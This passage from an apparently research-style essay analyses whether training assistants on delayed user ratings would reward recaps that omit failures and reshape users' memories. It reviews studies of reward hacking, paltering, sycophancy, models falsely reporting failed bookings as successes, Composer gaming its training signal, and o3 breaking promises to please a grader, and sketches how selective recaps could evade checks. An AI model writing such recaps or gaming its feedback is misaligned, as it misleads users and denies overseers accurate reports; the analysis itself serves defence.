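| Campus tour, one week later | 66% | 40% | 44% (not reliably different) | 71% |
| Scavenger hunt, shortly after review | 80% | 51% | 66% | 70% |

The 18-point drop in the first row is larger than in most word-list experiments, even though the activities had little in common beyond the setting. The drop is also surprising because selective retrieval usually helps people recall the rest after a two-day delay. But the laboratory and the photographs of the same surroundings may have restored the original context on their own, as category labels did when they made selective retrieval impair recall instead of helping it.

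The drop disappeared in a second experiment, when Koutstaal and colleagues used a recognition test or gave specific cues. This supports the earlier prediction that a rating form that names the bad hotel would largely undo the effect. Repetition may matter too, because the same group found little or no impairment in earlier experiments, where people watched events on video and many reviewed the photographs only once.

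After a week, the campus tour results show the pattern expected from the word lists, with strengthening but no reliable forgetting. But these participants had already taken the same recall test a week earlier, which is itself retrieval practice.

In a later experiment, Cinel and colleagues let people choose which of their own photographs they wanted to remember and which they wanted to forget. The review then improved recall of the first set and impaired recall of the second. So whoever selects the material for a review can influence both what people remember and what they forget. An agent would make that selection in its recap, and the user might not know it had.

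All of these reviews required effort. On the campus tour, for instance, people saw a photograph with the first two letters of the object's name, and had to name the object and recall a comment about it. Most users would put less effort into reading a digest, so these experiments probably overstate how much it would make them forget.

A developer could test whether an assistant writes selective recaps without studying anyone's memory. The developer would give the assistant a log of a month's bookings, including the user's complaints, which show that the user knew about the failures. The assistant would then write one recap limited to five bookings and another with no limit. If it left the failures out of only the limited recap, it would be treating them as less important than the successes. Lack of space could not explain leaving them out of the unlimited recap.

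## Whether training on delayed ratings would reward selective recaps

An assistant that mentions every failure today could still learn to leave failures out if that led to better ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a language model's outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

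The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. The statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training can find outputs that score well without being correspondingly useful, which is usually called *reward hacking*. A selective recap that raised the rating for the same ten bookings would be an example.

### Ratings that come after the outcome

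Liang and colleagues blame immediate ratings for a similar problem. Their shoppers became less satisfied once they learned how their purchases had turned out. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. A chatbot can therefore get a better rating by raising expectations, for example by exaggerating a product's good features and playing down its bad ones.

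Their solution is to show evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the chatbot. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a choice. A second language model then simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer wanted.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each scenario had three options with eight features each, which only the chatbot could see. They measured satisfaction and also true utility, which was −1 if the customer's purchase didn't meet their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable option. Utility was less than 1 if they bought a suitable option that cost more.

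The table gives the shopping results for a small model, Llama-2-7B, with simulated customers. PPO and DPO are two common training methods. PPO uses a separate reward model, and DPO trains directly on evaluators' choices between pairs of outputs.

| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, with hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
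| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, with hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Chatbots trained on immediate feedback almost always pleased customers but left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. In the restaurant and course scenarios, training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training with hindsight improved true utility.

The study with 200 human shoppers also included a chatbot trained with hindsight. People initially rated it 3.69 out of 5, about the same as the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, its rating was 3.71, while the other chatbot's had fallen by more than a point. Hindsight training produced a true utility of 0.43 and a regret rate of 23%, compared with −0.16 and 64% for immediate feedback.

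This is good evidence for waiting to collect ratings until outcomes are known, but the study hardly tested memory because the shoppers could see the outcome. The method works because the chatbot's description of the product can affect the simulated outcome only by changing what the customer buys.

A real delay doesn't offer the same protection. The travel user uses the bookings, reads the assistant's recap and gives a rating later. If the recap affects what the user remembers, the assistant's words again influence the rating, now through the user's view of the past instead of the future.

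### The incentive in symbols

Let *o* stand for the month's outcomes and *m* for the recap. The outcomes the user recalls when rating depend on both, so we can write them as *k(o, m)*. If the rating *R* depends on what the user recalls, training pushes the agent toward a higher average value of

*R(k(o, m))*

The agent can raise this value by achieving better outcomes or by writing a different recap. To isolate the second way, hold *o* fixed and compare a selective recap with a complete one:

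*g = average R after the selective recap − average R after the complete recap*

Whenever *g* is positive, the agent gains by being selective. In the earlier model with ten bookings, a selective recap raised the score from 3.4 to 3.9. A complete recap would leave the score at 3.4 if it strengthened all ten memories equally. Turning one of the four bad bookings into a good one would raise the score only to 3.8. Leaving the four failures out of a message could therefore raise the score slightly more than fixing one of them, with much less work.

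The value of *g* reflects forgetting, stronger memories of the good bookings, and the user's ignorance of the overpriced train ticket, which a complete recap would have revealed. The formula leaves out the possibility that a cheerful recap might improve the rating directly, without changing what the user recalls. For a user who simply reports an opinion formed during the month, *g* will be close to zero.

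### What training needs to find a selective recap

Even if selective recaps earn better ratings, training will favor them only if the agent controls the recap and the developer includes it among the outputs that training adjusts. If a fixed template lists every booking, the agent cannot learn to leave any out.

Training would reward selective recaps only if it also credited the recap for the rating. A rating at the end of the month follows hundreds of actions, and the training method has to work out which of them helped. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with Ash, a mental health chatbot. They wanted users to come back in the following days, but a single reply has little visible effect on whether users return.

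Researchers trained a model to predict 39 user behaviors, including thanking the chatbot, ending the session and returning later, and used its predictions to choose among candidate replies. Choosing replies only by whether users would return improved predicted retention less than half as much as choosing by a mix of 26 signals. The selected reply's typical advantage was 0.010 using predicted return alone and 0.140 using the mix, although a sum of 26 signals would naturally vary more. These comparisons used simulated conversations, but a chatbot trained on the mix also retained more users in a live test.

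A recap should be easier to credit for the user's rating than an ordinary reply, because it covers the whole month and may be the last long message the user reads before rating. Reinforcement learning also often gives an action less credit the longer the reward takes to arrive, which would favor the recap over a booking made in the first week.

Developers could make the credit problem easier still by adding quicker signals, as Zhu and colleagues did. But some quick signals reward flattery. In their simulations, rewarding only users' agreement with the chatbot achieved 95% of the improvement in predicted retention that the mix of signals did. If a developer rewarded the chatbot when users thanked it for a recap, a pleasant recap could bring a reward before the user had forgotten anything.

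Training also needs variation, because it can reinforce only what the agent sometimes does. An assistant that listed all ten bookings every month would never receive the higher ratings that come from leaving four out. Variation is probably easy to find, since the coding agents that Smyth and colleagues tested differed from run to run in whether they disclosed gaps in their work.

Finally, the effect has to stand out from the noise in the ratings. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of ratings needed for each type of recap to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

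*n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²*

In the human study by Liang and colleagues, ratings given with hindsight had a standard deviation of 1.10 for the better chatbot. With that much noise, detecting a half-point difference would take about 80 ratings of each type of recap. A difference of 0.3 points, roughly what strengthening alone produced in the earlier model, would take about 215, and a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,900. Training doesn't involve a significance test before each adjustment, so these numbers are only a rough guide. These samples are small for a product with millions of users but large for one with a few hundred.

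Real feedback may be noisier. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Cursor's coding agent, Composer, on users' responses to its work. They needed large batches to see progress, even though each training cycle used billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from user interactions. They also expect agents to work on longer tasks and users to give feedback less often, but on finished outcomes instead of single edits. That feedback would be more like the delayed ratings in the travel example.

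### What happened when models trained on user feedback

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) showed theoretically that training can reward concealment when the evaluator has a limited view of what an agent does. In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can hide error messages. The evaluator reads a log that doesn't mention the second piece, which means the agent either never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the agent to hide errors.

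Lang and colleagues proved a more general result for cases in which what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. If the behavior that looks best to the evaluator differs from the behavior that is best, an agent trained to look best must engage in deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means making the evaluator overestimate the agent's work more than the best agent would. Overjustification means sacrificing real value to correct an underestimate, as an assistant would if it spent its time documenting good bookings instead of improving bad ones.

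Their model assumes that the agent's description of events doesn't affect what the evaluator sees, and that the evaluator has no internal state that changes over time. Neither assumption fits a recap given to a user who forgets. In the travel example, the user may have seen every failure in May but remember only some of them in June. Forgetting would then leave the user with a partial view, and the agent's recap would influence which failures they remember.

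Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the danger by training small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the model reported the error. After training, the model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, tried to talk users out of booking, or carried on as if it had never used the tool.

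The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already gone through safety training and rarely behaved this way at first. The training method included no special search for deception and relied on random variation in the model's replies. Even so, harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds.

In another task, only 2% of a therapy chatbot's simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users and behaved properly with the others. A travel assistant might learn to write selective recaps only for users who rate from memory, and an average over all users could hide the problem.

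These results apply to ratings that came after one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behavior did not increase significantly beyond the level reached with shorter training. They attributed this to the limits of their method, not to any safety benefit of longer tasks. A month of bookings has far more than ten steps, so their experiments don't show that a rating delayed that long would have the same effect.

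OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the flattering April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began withdrawing the update four days after the release started.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports training on another kind of reaction, users marking a reply with "love". A reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of these reactions across ten updates, but the model would have put too much weight on positive tone if used alone. A recap of six successes has a more positive tone than one that adds four failures.

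Cursor's agent, Composer, learned to keep failures from counting against it in training. The developers originally discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, so it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since training didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Both exploits appeared in a real product, but they hid failures from the training system rather than from users' memory.

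*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines *paltering*, the closest match to a selective recap. Paltering is misleading people with statements that are literally true, as when an adviser might mention an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. Training on immediate satisfaction increased paltering by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios and by about 7.9% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios.

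Paltering also became more harmful. It was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the shopper's true utility before training and 0.89 afterward. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model identified the paltering, and human judges often disagreed about such labels. The shift toward selective truths is still notable because nobody had asked for it. But these statements came before the shopper's decision and concealed facts the shopper had never known.

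No study appears to have trained a model on delayed ratings and then tested what its users remembered. Researchers have instead studied chatbots set up to mislead. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot that asked misleading questions produced nearly three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition, and a week later 36.8% of responses still reflected the false information. Chatbots can evidently affect what people remember, but this one did not learn to do so from ratings.

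*Enhancing Long-term RAG Chatbots with Psychological Models of Memory Importance and Forgetting* (2024) applies retrieval-induced forgetting to a chatbot's stored memories, not to the user's memory.

### Why no intention is required

An agent could learn to write selective recaps even if it doesn't represent the user's memory and its developer doesn't want such recaps. Suppose it leaves out failures in some months to be brief, and users rate it 0.3 points higher in those months. Training on those ratings would make it more likely to leave out failures.

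Williams and colleagues asked one of their trained models to reason before replying, and it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A travel assistant might similarly justify a selective recap by reasoning that a stressed user would prefer a positive summary. This reasoning wouldn't show whether the assistant was trying to mislead the user, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its reply.

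A model could also produce selective recaps more deliberately, because it believes its grader rewards them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that merely does what training has rewarded from a *reward-seeker*, which acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The two can behave identically in training, so the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader and checked whether its behavior changed.

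Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking its promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
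|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. A similar trend appeared across 14 coding evaluations, although its strength varied.

A reward-seeking agent could write a selective recap even if it had never been rewarded for one. It would only have to believe that users give higher scores after good news. It wouldn't need the hundreds of varied recaps and ratings that ordinary reinforcement requires, or any knowledge of retrieval-induced forgetting. Højmark and colleagues did not test recaps, and a released model would normally have had safety training, so this risk is hypothetical.

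### When a selective recap would backfire

A user who notices that the bad hotel is missing may trust the assistant less and lower the score. If the user catches the omission with probability *q* and then takes off *c* points, a selective recap pays only when

*(1 − q) × g > q × c*

Suppose a selective recap gains half a rating point when the user doesn't notice that it is selective and loses a full point when they do. Being selective then raises the average rating as long as fewer than one user in three notices. If the gain is only 0.3 points, the limit falls to less than one in four.

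Users are most likely to notice if a recap leaves out a prominent failure, such as the missed flight, and least likely to notice if it leaves out the room with one bed. Training could therefore favor a recap that mentions the missed flight and omits the other failures. Such a recap might seem more candid than one that mentions no failures, and it would pass a check only for whether it mentioned any problem.

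Suspecting that silence hides failures can also protect users. In the software example, hiding errors stopped benefiting the agent when the evaluator thought it likely enough that a silent log concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues also describe an ideal evaluator who knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it, and who would therefore give accurate ratings even with a limited view. A real user who knew that the assistant never mentioned failures could discount its recaps, but would still have to guess how many failures were missing.

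Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempted reward hack effectively becomes a bug report. That works for broken code, which users tend to notice, but a user who has forgotten the room with one bed can't report it.

Late recaps may also revive memories of failures, which would reduce *g* or make it negative. But if the agent decides when to send its recap, training could favor recaps sent soon after the bookings, when selective retrieval is more likely to cause forgetting. Sending recaps on a fixed schedule would prevent this.

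### Remedies and the links they break

A remedy can keep a selective recap from biasing the user's rating, remove the agent's incentive to write one, or do both. The incentive matters because a biased recap does more harm if training then makes later recaps more biased. The table gives the likely effects of four remedies, which no experiment described here has compared.

| Remedy | Could a selective recap still bias the rating? | Could training still favor selective recaps? |
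|---|---|---|
| Ask for the rating before the recap | No, if the agent has sent no earlier recap of the same events | No, under the same condition |
| Show a complete list of outcomes with the rating form | Somewhat, if the user skims the list | Somewhat, for the same reason |
| Require recaps to include failures | Yes, through their wording | Yes, toward gentler wording |
| Have a separate system write the recap | Yes | No, unless the developer picks that system by its ratings |

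The simplest remedy is to ask for the rating before sending the recap. The user still relies on memory, which may be incomplete, but the recap can't have influenced it. The developer has to count informal messages as recaps, though, because "Glad Denver went so well!" is a short selective recap even if the official one arrives after the rating. The form should also ask only about events since the last recap, because a question about the assistant in general would let earlier recaps affect the answer.

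A complete list of outcomes makes what the user considers depend less on the recap and more on what happened. It also comes closest to the hindsight feedback of Liang and colleagues. Their results suggest that completeness matters, since partial hindsight only narrowed the gap between satisfaction and true utility, while full hindsight aligned the two.

The list would have to include how each booking turned out. "Chicago hotel, two nights" might remind the user of the long trip to the meeting, but "Chicago hotel, an hour from the meeting" certainly would. Complaints, refunds and changed reservations could supply these details, and a price check could reveal the overpriced train ticket. But if the assistant compiled the list, it would be a second recap with the same incentive problem.

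Requiring recaps to include failures should protect users' memory of them, but this requirement is hard to enforce. Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

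An assistant under a similar rule might write that the Chicago hotel was "slightly outside the center". This would pass a check for the hotel's name but make the problem sound minor. A stricter rule could require the recap to quote the user's own complaint. It could also compare the share of failures mentioned with the share of successes mentioned, so that including the missed flight wouldn't be enough to pass if the recap left out the other three problems.

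A separate recap writer breaks the link between the recap and the reward. Liang and colleagues used the same principle when they simulated outcomes independently of what the chatbot had told the customer. When they ran the simulation with the small chatbot's own underlying model, it was less accurate than with a larger model, but true utility with PPO was still positive, at 0.12 compared with 0.18 for the larger model. The simulation could contain mistakes, but training did not reward the chatbot for causing them.

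A separate writer could also produce recaps that are too positive. These would inflate the assistant's ratings, but training wouldn't reward the assistant for making the recaps more selective. The writer should work from booking records and user complaints, because if the assistant supplied the notes, it could leave failures out of them.

The developer can also bring the incentive back without training the recap writer. If a company tests two recap systems and keeps the one whose users give higher ratings, and that system omits more failures, the company has selected for omission just as training would have. OpenAI released its flattering update partly because the users who tried it seemed to like it. A company comparing recap systems should therefore judge them by how accurately users can describe the month afterward rather than by their ratings.
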